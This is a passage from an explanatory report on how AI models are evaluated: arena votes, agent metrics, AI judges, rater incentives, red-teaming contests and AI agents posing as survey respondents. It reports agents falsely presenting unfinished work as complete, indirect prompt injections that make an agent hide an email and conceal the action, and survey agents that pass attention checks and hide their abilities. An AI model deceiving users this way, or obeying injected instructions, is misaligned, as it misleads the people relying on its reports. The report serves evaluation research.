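| Claims found to be true | 87% | 89% |

At an 87% success rate per claim, a reply with five claims would be entirely correct only about half the time if errors occurred independently (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in certain replies, so more than half would be free of them. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government matters, which include the tenant's question.

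Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Giving factuality more weight lowered the scores of most of the models that voters liked best. OpenAI's and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, but OpenAI's newest models at the time were generally more accurate.

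This is good evidence that an arena ranking is a poor guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence that voters can't recognise a false claim. The correlation is between scores for whole models. If most models make similar numbers of errors, other qualities will determine their ranking, even if voters vote against every error they see. A more direct test would be to take battles in which only one reply contained a false claim and count how often voters chose the other one.

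Arena combines votes and facts by choosing the scores that best predict both:

$$\text{total error} = (1-w) \times \text{error in predicting votes} + w \times \text{error in predicting factuality results}$$

The default weight w is 25%, but at launch visitors had to switch the factuality ranking on. With two models, the combined win rate is a weighted average. If A wins 60% of the votes but averages 40% on factuality, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and its rating lead falls from 70 points to 35.

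Arena says that at a weight of 25%, models that aren't factual "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Whether that is true depends on how close the vote is. A model with 60% of the votes would stay ahead of its rival unless its factuality result fell below 20%. If it had only 50.5% of the votes, it would fall behind with a factuality result below 48.5%. Small differences in accuracy can therefore change the order near the top of the ranking, where scores are close. The choice of 25% is a judgment about how much accuracy matters compared with everything else people like, so no evidence could show that it is correct, and a law firm might reasonably choose 80%.

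Arena also chose how to score cautious answers. If only one reply makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false. A reply with no checkable claims never loses on factuality, and Arena relies on votes to penalize unhelpful replies. Users still write the prompts, and their votes carry most of the weight in the ranking, but they don't help decide which claims are true.

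### Agents whose work nobody watches

Voters have an even harder job when a model works for half an hour on a task with many steps. In Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, visitors give an agent real work, such as writing a program or analysing a company's accounts. In one week, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, such as searching the web or running a command. Few people would read through every call in one session, let alone compare two sessions.

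So Arena dropped the paired vote. It assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens. Because chance decides which model each person gets, the users and tasks should be similar for every model, and a difference in average results should reflect the model. A model's "net improvement" is its average result minus the average across all the models. If its tasks succeed 72% of the time and the overall average is 65%, its net improvement is 7 points. The first version averaged five signals:

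| Signal | What Arena measures | Does it need a user's reaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for a task | Yes |
| Praise and complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake | Yes |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover after a failed one | No |
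| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | No |

Arena calls this a causal method, and the random assignment justifies the name. But random assignment ensures only that the sessions are comparable, and the first signal is recorded only when a user clicks. Suppose two models each satisfy 700 users out of 1,000. With the first model, 30% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users click, so the recorded success rate is the true 70%. The second model has a friendly manner that leads half of its satisfied users to click, but only a quarter of its dissatisfied ones. Its recorded success rate is 82%, even though it satisfied the same number of users.

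Randomisation also can't correct for faults that users never notice. Arena observed agents presenting unfinished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent will click approve, and the session will count as a success. Command errors and made-up tools are easier to count reliably, but they are weak evidence of whether the finished work was good.

The choice of signals therefore strongly affects the results. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models up to 22 November, lists task completion, praise and complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first for task completion, slightly ahead of Fable, so Fable's overall lead must come from the other signals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also reports that many models moved after Arena changed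 the definition of a signal in autumn 2026.

### Counting failures and testing refusals

The Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, checks agent sessions for specific kinds of misconduct. The changelog lists actions the user hadn't authorised, false attribution, and "deceptive completion", in which an agent claims to have finished work it hasn't done. The public contributes real tasks and real files that an agent could damage, but users' satisfaction isn't enough to judge an agent's conduct, because a user who has been successfully deceived will still be satisfied.

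Its 90,000 sessions give each of the 27 models an average of about 3,300, which is plenty for measuring common failures but few for measuring rare ones. Even a model with no recorded failures in 3,300 sessions could have a true failure rate as high as about one in 1,100, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that deleted a company's files once in every 2,000 sessions might easily complete the evaluation without doing so.

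User approval is misleading when the request itself is harmful. Someone who asks an agent to write a scam email will be pleased if it does so, but the victims don't get to rate it. Arena's agent safety ranking, published in early December 2026, uses requests of this kind, but other AI models, rather than the users who made the requests, judge whether the agents helped. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents worked in an isolated environment with no internet connection.

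On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate (3.6%), and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest (44.2%). Agents went along with fraud more often than with cyberattacks (18.9% against 11.6%). Those that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action.

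The share of requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts was 28.8% on average, and 68.3% for the MiniMax model. A simpler explanation than the one 凤凰网 gave, that a model's defences weaken when someone keeps asking, is that each attempt is another chance to succeed. If the MiniMax model had complied at random in 44.2% of attempts, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The actual share is much lower, so the model must refuse some requests consistently and accept others most of the time.

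In this ranking, the public supplies only the requests. Arena decides which ones a model should refuse, and an automated system checks whether it did. The requests are realistic, but nobody rephrases one after a refusal, as a determined criminal would. Arena described the ranking as a preview and planned to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini next.

### Can AI judges see more than people?

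AI judges differ in what their makers train them to do. AutoEval, the system that estimates a new model's score before enough votes arrive, is trained to imitate voters. Arena trained it on millions of past votes and reports that it predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5. When Arena trained a version on data up to April 2026 and tested it on models released later, its ranking correlated with the live-vote ranking at above 0.98. AutoEval is therefore a good substitute for voters, but if voters prefer cheerful, long-winded errors, it will score those errors highly too.

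A general-purpose model used as a judge has biases of its own. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or following instructions. AI judges can also favour longer answers more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted an AI judge's verdicts to estimate which answer it would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena voters also favour longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the judge became better at recognising correct answers.

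AI judges also favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that they choose them 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, for example, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. Comparing the judge with people is sensible, because a strong model may deserve to win most of its battles. But a model might sometimes prefer its own answer because it is correct in a way that voters missed.

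Earlier research gives some reasons for the bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own text from text by people and other models. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, their preference for their own text grew in proportion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of the preference was justified, because stronger models wrote better answers. The preference was harmful when a judge had answered the question wrongly and then preferred its own answer.

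That may be ignorance rather than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Measurements that don't account for this will exaggerate self-preference. Stopping models from judging their own answers would address favouritism, but if the cause is ignorance, another model with the same gaps in its knowledge will make the same mistake.

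Judges who don't know the answer can be helped by a way to check it. Arena's factuality system searches the web, and in November 2026 the company described a judge that uses an application instead of only looking at it. An AI judge relying on memory might accept the invented housing law as readily as the tenant did, but one that searches for the law has a chance of finding that it doesn't exist.

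## What do participants gain, and how does that affect their answers?

The rewards an evaluation offers affect who takes part and how they behave. An arena gives the same reward, free use of the models, to people who check every claim, people who click at random and people who never vote. The tenant could have spent ten minutes finding out that the housing law didn't exist, but the arena offered no extra reward for doing so. Other evaluations offer money, credits, prizes or a chance to influence something.

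| Incentive | Whom it tends to attract | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to models | People who want to use AI or try new models | Sending prompts, whether or not a vote follows |
| Hourly pay | People who take online studies for extra income | Finishing the session to an acceptable standard |
| Pay per task | People who can do small jobs quickly | Speed |
| Credits | Heavy users of AI, and people looking for rewards | Whatever kind of feedback earns the most |
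| Contest points and prizes | Skilled attackers and competitive hobbyists | Finding the failures that the rules score |
| Civic motives | People who care about the subject | Having an effect on the outcome |

HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour. Paying for time reduces the reward for rushing, although online studies usually pay a fixed sum based on how long the work should take, so a fast finisher still earns more per hour. Paying per task rewards speed much more. At five cents a judgement, someone who makes one a minute earns $3 an hour, and someone who makes one every ten seconds earns $18. Participants can also earn more by letting an AI model do the judging. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for work paid by the task, was due to stop accepting new users on 30 July 2026, according to *Amazon’s ‘Artificial Artificial Intelligence’ Is Being Eaten by AI* (Wright, 2026).

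Status can encourage speed too. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026) asked people which of eight drawings of a network they liked best, and encouraged them with messages such as "You have labeled more graphs than 85.71% of users!" Participants made 64,222 judgements, averaging 9.6 seconds each. That may be long enough to choose a pretty drawing, but comparing two legal letters takes longer.

People with civic motives, such as Community Notes raters, may read more carefully because they care about the subject, but many of them already favor one side for the same reason.

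### Yupp's experiment with paid votes

Yupp, an arena that opened in June 2025, paid people directly for their opinions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), it offered more than 500 models. Users spent credits on prompts and earned credits by saying which answer they preferred and why. Better feedback earned more credits, which users could exchange for cryptocurrency or ordinary money.

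In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, Amanda Caswell described earning money on Yupp. After each round of feedback, a digital scratch card revealed a reward, usually between 0 and 250 credits. A thousand credits were worth $1, and Yupp capped payouts at $10 a day and $50 a month. Caswell made $6 in about half an hour. Unless free starting credits made up part of that total, she needed at least 24 cards at 25 cents or less each, or about one every 75 seconds, which leaves little time to write a prompt and read two answers.

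The rewards could influence what users asked as well as how they voted. Caswell reported that users tended to earn more for prompts involving coding, image generation or logic puzzles, and for selecting more feedback options. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), a pseudonymous guide for people seeking rewards, advised users to make 10 to 20 comparisons a day and always pick a winner. It also suggested comments such as "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy", which users could write without checking any facts. The guide does not show how most users behaved.

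a16z crypto, one of Yupp's investors, was more confident, writing in *Investing in Yupp* that the same transparent rules applied to everyone and that "no one can manipulate the rewards or results". Yupp recorded judgements on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Such a record can prove that someone submitted a judgement, but not that they read the answers first.

Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. It had attracted over 1.3 million users and several paying AI labs, but its founder, Pankaj Gupta, said its main product hadn't gained enough traction. In a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance, Gupta mainly blamed the rise of agents, which are harder to evaluate by comparing two replies.

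That can't be the whole explanation, because Arena faced the same change. 凤凰网科技's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese news report, contrasted Yupp's closure with Arena's evaluation business, which had passed $100 million in annualised revenue. Yupp had to fund rewards as well as access to the models. If one user in twenty had reached the monthly cap, payouts would have been $3.25 million a month, about a tenth of the $33 million it had raised. Gupta didn't blame poor-quality votes, so the closure isn't evidence that payment lowers their quality.

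### What careless votes do to scores

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting on Arena by replacing 10% of about 55,000 public votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one didn't move. When they replaced only 5% of the votes, the model that rose five places in the 10% test fell two, so much of the movement probably depended on which votes they happened to replace. The 10% was an assumption, since nobody knows how many of Arena's real voters are careless.

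Hostile votes changed the rankings more. When the researchers gave 10% of the votes to a model they wanted to promote, the three models rose by four, seven and at least nine places. The paper's summary understates this effect, as it gives a maximum shift of five places for 10% of either kind of vote.

Random votes pull every result towards 50%. If r is the share of random votes and p is the win rate among careful voters, the recorded win rate is

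$$(1-r) \times p + r \times 0.5$$

A model that careful voters prefer 64% of the time leads by 100 points. If 10% of votes are random, its recorded win rate is 62.6% and its lead shrinks to about 89 points. If careless voters are equally common in every matchup, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same, given enough votes. With 10% random votes, the site needs about 23% more votes to detect the same lead.

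Careless votes do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose two models are equally good, but one gives the longer answer in 80% of their battles. If 10% of voters always click on the longer answer without reading either, that model wins 53% of the time (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80%). This gives it a lead of about 21 points, which could mean a difference of seven places near the top of Arena's ranking, and collecting more votes won't remove it. A voter who always clicks on the left-hand answer does less harm if the site places the answers at random.

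### How evaluators look for careless raters

The simplest tool is an attention check, an item that tells participants exactly what to do, such as "choose the left answer". Someone clicking at random between two options passes one check half the time but passes four in a row only 6% of the time. These checks catch people who aren't reading the instructions, but they don't show whether someone who reads the instructions also reads the answers properly.

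Questions with known answers test how well participants judge. An evaluator might mix ten into a session and require at least eight correct answers. About 5% of people who click at random would pass, while 7% of participants who are right 90% of the time would fail. The evaluator also has to write new questions regularly, because participants who are paid to pass will learn to recognise the old ones.

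Having several people rate the same reply reduces the harm done by careless raters without identifying them. If five people independently judge whether a reply is accurate, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, at five times the cost of asking one person.

A simple majority gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability and the correct answers together, using only the ratings. In this example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark the same 100 replies as accurate or inaccurate, and half of the replies really are accurate:

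| How they voted | Number of replies | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 98% |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 12 | 40% |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 14 | 77% |
| Cleo disagrees with the other two | 30 | 96% |

The method first treats the majority's verdicts as correct, which makes Ana right on 88 replies, Ben on 86 and Cleo on 70. It uses these figures to estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's reliability, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Here the reliability estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

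The table's last column shows the final probabilities. When Ana disagrees with both of the others, the method sides with Ana. It has no answer key, but Ana agrees with Ben on 74 replies and with Cleo on 58, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 56. The best explanation is that Ana makes the fewest mistakes. (The full method allows each rater to have one error rate for accurate replies and another for inaccurate ones.)

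This method works only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If Ben and Cleo are both fooled by a confident tone, they will agree on wrong verdicts. The method may then classify them as reliable and Ana as unreliable.

### When a minority looks like a mistake

The Dawid–Skene method also assumes that each item has one correct answer. That is true when raters judge whether a law exists, but may not be when they judge which reply about rent caps is better. If most raters are homeowners, the method could treat the homeowners' preference as the correct answer. A renter who agrees with them on 20% of the replies would then appear to be 20% accurate. Because that is worse than guessing, the method would count the renter's vote for a reply as evidence against it.

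Simpler filters can also remove people for holding a minority preference. Suppose 60 people consistently prefer one style of reply and 40 consistently prefer another. An evaluator who removes everyone who disagrees with the majority on more than half the items will remove all 40. The result changes from 60–40 to unanimous, and the evaluator might report this as an improvement in data quality.

Low agreement is normal on open-ended questions, even when raters try hard. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates judge essay-like answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students were committed to giving thoughtful ratings and had no time limit. Their agreement still ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a filter that rejects raters for low agreement could have rejected any of them.

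Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing people's overall rankings of the models, since people who disagree about single answers often agree more about which models are good. This requires more votes per person than most arena visitors cast. Another option is to repeat some comparisons with the replies' positions swapped, since people with unusual but firm preferences will stick to their choices.

HUMAINE checked effort instead of agreement. An AI judge monitored each conversation for single-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of disengagement, and participants who received three warnings had to leave. Petrova and colleagues reported that this affected fewer than 1.6% of participants. The check doesn't penalise unusual preferences, but it can't detect someone who writes sensible messages and then picks a winner at random.

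### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have tried to design payments that make honest answers profitable even when nobody can check them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 such schemes. The simplest pays two people when their answers match. A 2004 computer game used this rule to collect image labels, but the rule rewards guessing what other people will say. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx" if other players probably won't recognise the species.

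Peer prediction is meant to fix this by using one person's answer to score another's. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes a version that pays more for matching on an unusual answer. If two raters give the same answer, the payment is one divided by the share of answers it usually makes up. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Suppose raters usually call 80% of replies sound and 20% flawed. A match on "sound" pays 1.25 points, and a match on "flawed" pays 5. If you find a flaw, the chance that another rater finds one in the same reply rises from 20% to 40%. If you find none, it falls to 15%. When the other rater is honest, your options are:

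| What you think | What you report | Chance of a match | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Flawed | 40% | 2.00 |
| Flawed | Sound | 60% | 0.75 |
| Sound | Sound | 85% | 1.06 |
| Sound | Flawed | 15% | 0.75 |

Answering honestly earns the most in both cases, so it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Paying the same amount for every match would have encouraged you to hide the flaw, because answering "sound" matches 60% of the time.

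But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone else always answers "flawed", you earn 5 points every time by doing the same and nothing otherwise. Honest raters average only 1.25 points. Always answering "sound" also earns 1.25, with no need to read anything. Game theorists call these equilibria uninformative because the answers no longer depend on the replies. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes bringing back some direct checking through a hierarchy of workers in which honesty is the only equilibrium.

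Later schemes compare agreement across several tasks. In one design, a rater's reward is the rate at which two people agree on the same reply, minus the rate at which their verdicts on different replies match. Honest raters in the example above would earn 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08, while people who always answer "flawed" would earn 1 − 1 = 0.

However, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) explains, raters may earn even more by coordinating on a signal that the evaluator didn't intend. If they agree to call every long reply flawed, their ratings of the same reply will always match. If half of the replies are long, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, six times the reward for honesty.

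The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

If 30% of people prefer a plain reply to a decorated one, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 20%, choosing the plain reply earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. Choosing the decorated reply earns about −0.13, because 70% prefer it when people predicted 80%. Unlike a payment for matching, this rule can reward a minority for giving its real opinion.

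Honesty is an equilibrium here because people's own tastes affect their predictions. If you like plain replies, your taste is extra evidence that plain replies are popular, so you will expect a larger share of people to prefer them than someone with the opposite taste would. The average prediction includes those people's guesses, so you expect it to understate how many people share your true answer, which makes that answer the best one to give.

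The argument requires a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence in this way. It also requires the others to be honest. If everyone reversed both their answers and their predictions, their payments would stay the same, but the evaluator would get the wrong result.

Ordinary participants can give both kinds of answer. For *SP-Rank* (2026), 1,152 people ranked countries, films and paintings and predicted how others would rank them. There is less evidence that the payments make people more honest. In a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk by Alice Gao and colleagues, people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than under peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that the task took little effort and that nobody told participants that honesty was an equilibrium.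 A scheme designed to encourage effort could do better on a harder task.

In a more encouraging 2021 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment rules for ten forecasting tasks. Those paid to match the forecasts of a team of experts were significantly more accurate than those not paid for accuracy. But matching respected experts differs from matching anonymous strangers, and forecasts eventually have correct answers. Lehmann concluded that the evidence for these schemes is "sparse and weak", largely because most participants can't follow how their answers affect their pay.

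### Points and prizes in red-teaming contests

Contests avoid part of this problem because judges can often confirm that an attack worked, but organisers still decide which failures earn points. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, participants attacked eight language models in a contest laid out like a *Jeopardy!* quiz board. According to Michigan Public (2023), one square offered 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure or event. Participants had little reason to spend time on a serious fault that wasn't on the board.

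The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or about 42%. The winner had 21 of 24 accepted, or 88%. Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so neither percentage measures how often the models failed.

In the next year's contest, participants instead looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document describing what a model should and shouldn't do, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by one of the prizewinners. A trick that works once may earn points on a quiz board, but it does little to show that a model's documentation is wrong. In spring 2025, another contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), divided $171,800 among prizes for achievements including the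 total number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Prizes for quantity encourage people to reuse a method that works, but those who want a prize for being first have a reason to look where nobody has succeeded.

The current example is a recurring contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In one scenario, they try to make an agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack usually succeeds only if the agent takes the harmful action and doesn't reveal it in its final reply.

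*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on the first contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Neither rate shows how often agents fail in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers seldom know that much.

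The count also depends on who takes part, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. For example, experts might succeed in 10% of their attacks on a model, and beginners in 1%. If experts make half of 1,000 attacks, about 55 will succeed in total. If experts make only a tenth, about 19 will succeed, although the model is the same. The organisers removed identical attacks from the count, but their method treats two attacks that differ only by a comma as separate.

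Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the counts. The site hid the models' names and assigned each participant a default model effectively at random, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and uneven effort is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference. However, the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models but not for Gemini.

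Gray Swan has held several more rounds, the latest in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public challenge with larger prizes, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. If the attackers' success rate falls between rounds, the models may have become safer, the scenarios may have become harder, or the best attackers may have stayed away.

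## How many of the answers come from AI instead of people?

Suppose a paid panel asks someone which of the two letters about the broken boiler is better and why. The easiest way to produce a thoughtful-looking answer is to paste both letters into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The evaluator has then paid for a human judgement but received an AI model's. If they had used an AI judge openly, they would at least know which model gave the verdict.

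Estimates of how often participants use AI run from under 1% to over 80%. These estimates come from different platforms and count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often lump together people who get help from AI, single agents that complete a survey, and agents that work inside a panel without human involvement.

In the mildest case, a person takes part but asks a chatbot for help. The vote is still human if they choose a letter themselves and have the chatbot tidy up their explanation. It isn't if they ask the chatbot which letter is better, even though the two submissions may look identical.

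An account holder can also give the link to an agent, which reads the letters, votes, and answers the questions about age and politics. This can distort the reweighting as well as the vote. In the earlier example of a panel with too few older participants, each older person's vote counted four times as much as a younger person's. An agent that claimed to be 70 would get the same extra weight.

An operator might run many accounts that submit AI-generated answers to collect the fees. If one model answers for fifty accounts, the evaluator may record fifty people agreeing and calculate a confidence interval as if each had decided independently. Someone could also use these accounts to promote a particular model, but an operator who wants only the fees can distort the result unintentionally.

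### When a model grades itself

In evaluations of AI, unlike most opinion surveys, the chatbot a participant consults may be one of the competitors. This matters because AI judges favour their own answers. The model in the earlier example won 40% of its battles when people judged them and 68% when it judged them itself. If 6% of participants secretly let that model decide, its recorded win rate would rise to 41.7%, a gain of about 12 points on Arena's scale, or around four places near the top. If 36% did so, it would win about half its battles and appear as good as its rivals. Participants will probably use whichever chatbot is most popular, so its developer would gain the most.

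Hidden AI answers can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Before relying on an AI judge, evaluators usually check how often it agrees with people. Suppose it agrees with 65% of answers that people write themselves, but 30% of the supposedly human answers come from participants who consulted the same model, and the judge agrees with 95% of those. The measured agreement would be 74% (0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 95%), because the judge is partly being compared with its own model's answers.

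Most evidence on how many participants use AI comes from surveys with written answers, and the rate may be different when people vote between two replies. Clicking on a reply takes less effort than asking a chatbot which one to pick, so people may use AI less for voting than for writing.

### AI use on Prolific and Mechanical Turk

In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a text summarisation task. They relied on typing records and on software that classifies text as human- or AI-written. By late 2024, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions.

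A newer study, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), compared two platforms using 250 responses to a survey about drones and privacy, collected in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every written answer, or admitted to using AI. For the version of the survey without copying and pasting, they had to rely on other signs.

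| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Standard (5 minutes) | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Longer (10 minutes) | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Standard, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Standard | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Standard, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. All participants had an approval rating above 98%, so a good record on Mechanical Turk did little to guarantee human answers. The Prolific figures are much less certain, because 8% of 50 is only four people. The true share could be from about 2% to 19%, and the fall from four people to none after the request could easily be chance.

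The 83.7% is not an exact count of AI-written answers either, because it includes anyone who had a chatbot correct their grammar and could include people who reported using AI only because they were clicking at random. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the standard version had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Disabling copying and pasting reduced suspected AI use, but about 29% of the participants under this restriction gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about combining people's data. The record of participants' typing was also missing from about 14% of responses, possibly because participants had tampered with the page.

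Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just read, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest, since all the chatbots they tried got the question right. If people did the same when evaluating AI, they could submit a random vote with a fluent explanation written by a chatbot.

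### Agents that pass the usual checks

Attention checks do little to stop an AI agent that reads every question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an artificial survey respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini. It kept a memory of its earlier answers and was given a new age, education, income and political party for each run. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts at 20 kinds of attention check, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Completing a survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey might pay $1.50.

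Westwood's agent also guessed the researchers' hypothesis in over 84% of trials in a repeat of an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack democracies. Its answers supported that hypothesis by over 20 percentage points more than people's answers had. Agents like this could add votes for whichever reply the evaluator seems to favor, whereas careless people mostly add noise.

The study shows what an agent can do, and Westwood did not claim that such agents dominate panels. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the model instead of having the agent operate a survey page. Rothschild and colleagues point out that an agent on a managed panel must also build up an account history and avoid checks for coordinated activity. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse, so the group's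 objection that Westwood withheld the code is only partly correct. Two of the five people who signed the group's letter have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal rejected the letter.

Small models that anyone can download can now do much of the same work. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three of them 600 times on a mock survey, using one ordinary machine. The agents usually finished, and they passed all the attention checks on the two pages of questions. One page asked about pictures, which these models couldn't see, but they found the answers in text labels in the page's code. When the researchers made those labels meaningless, accuracy on the picture check fell towards chance. A model that could see images still did well on that check, though it often failed to finish the survey. Removing the labels'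 meaning also makes the survey harder for blind participants, who use software that reads the labels aloud.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents 40 times each. The table shows how often some of the paper's checks caught an agent.

| Check | Average detection rate | Agents caught every time | Agents never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
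| Tick-box that people can't see | 59% | 1 | 0 |
| Most effective hidden instruction | 56% | 5 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA (scores how human a session looks) | 34% | 2 | 3 |
| Record of attempts to paste | 22% | 2 | 7 |
| Trick question about a visual illusion | 14% | 0 | 2 |
| Asking whether the participant used AI | 6% | 0 | 6 |
| Cloudflare (detects automated traffic) | 0% | 0 | 9 |

The hidden instruction caught the agents built on freely available software but none of the fully commercial ones, and the record of pasting caught only commercial ones. An evaluator therefore needs several checks. Three of the agents ran entirely on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity after setup. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

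Written answers separated the agents from 3,242 people on Prolific more clearly than timing or ratings did. But the study compared group averages, so it doesn't show how often someone could correctly tell whether a single answer came from an agent or a person. Written answers may also have separated the groups more clearly partly because of the method, since a numerical representation of text can differ in many more ways than a rating from 0 to 10.

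### How many agents are on real panels?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five that people rarely failed but commercial agents often failed. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then gave the survey to participants on seven online platforms.

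*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by a team led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found far fewer AI agents.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
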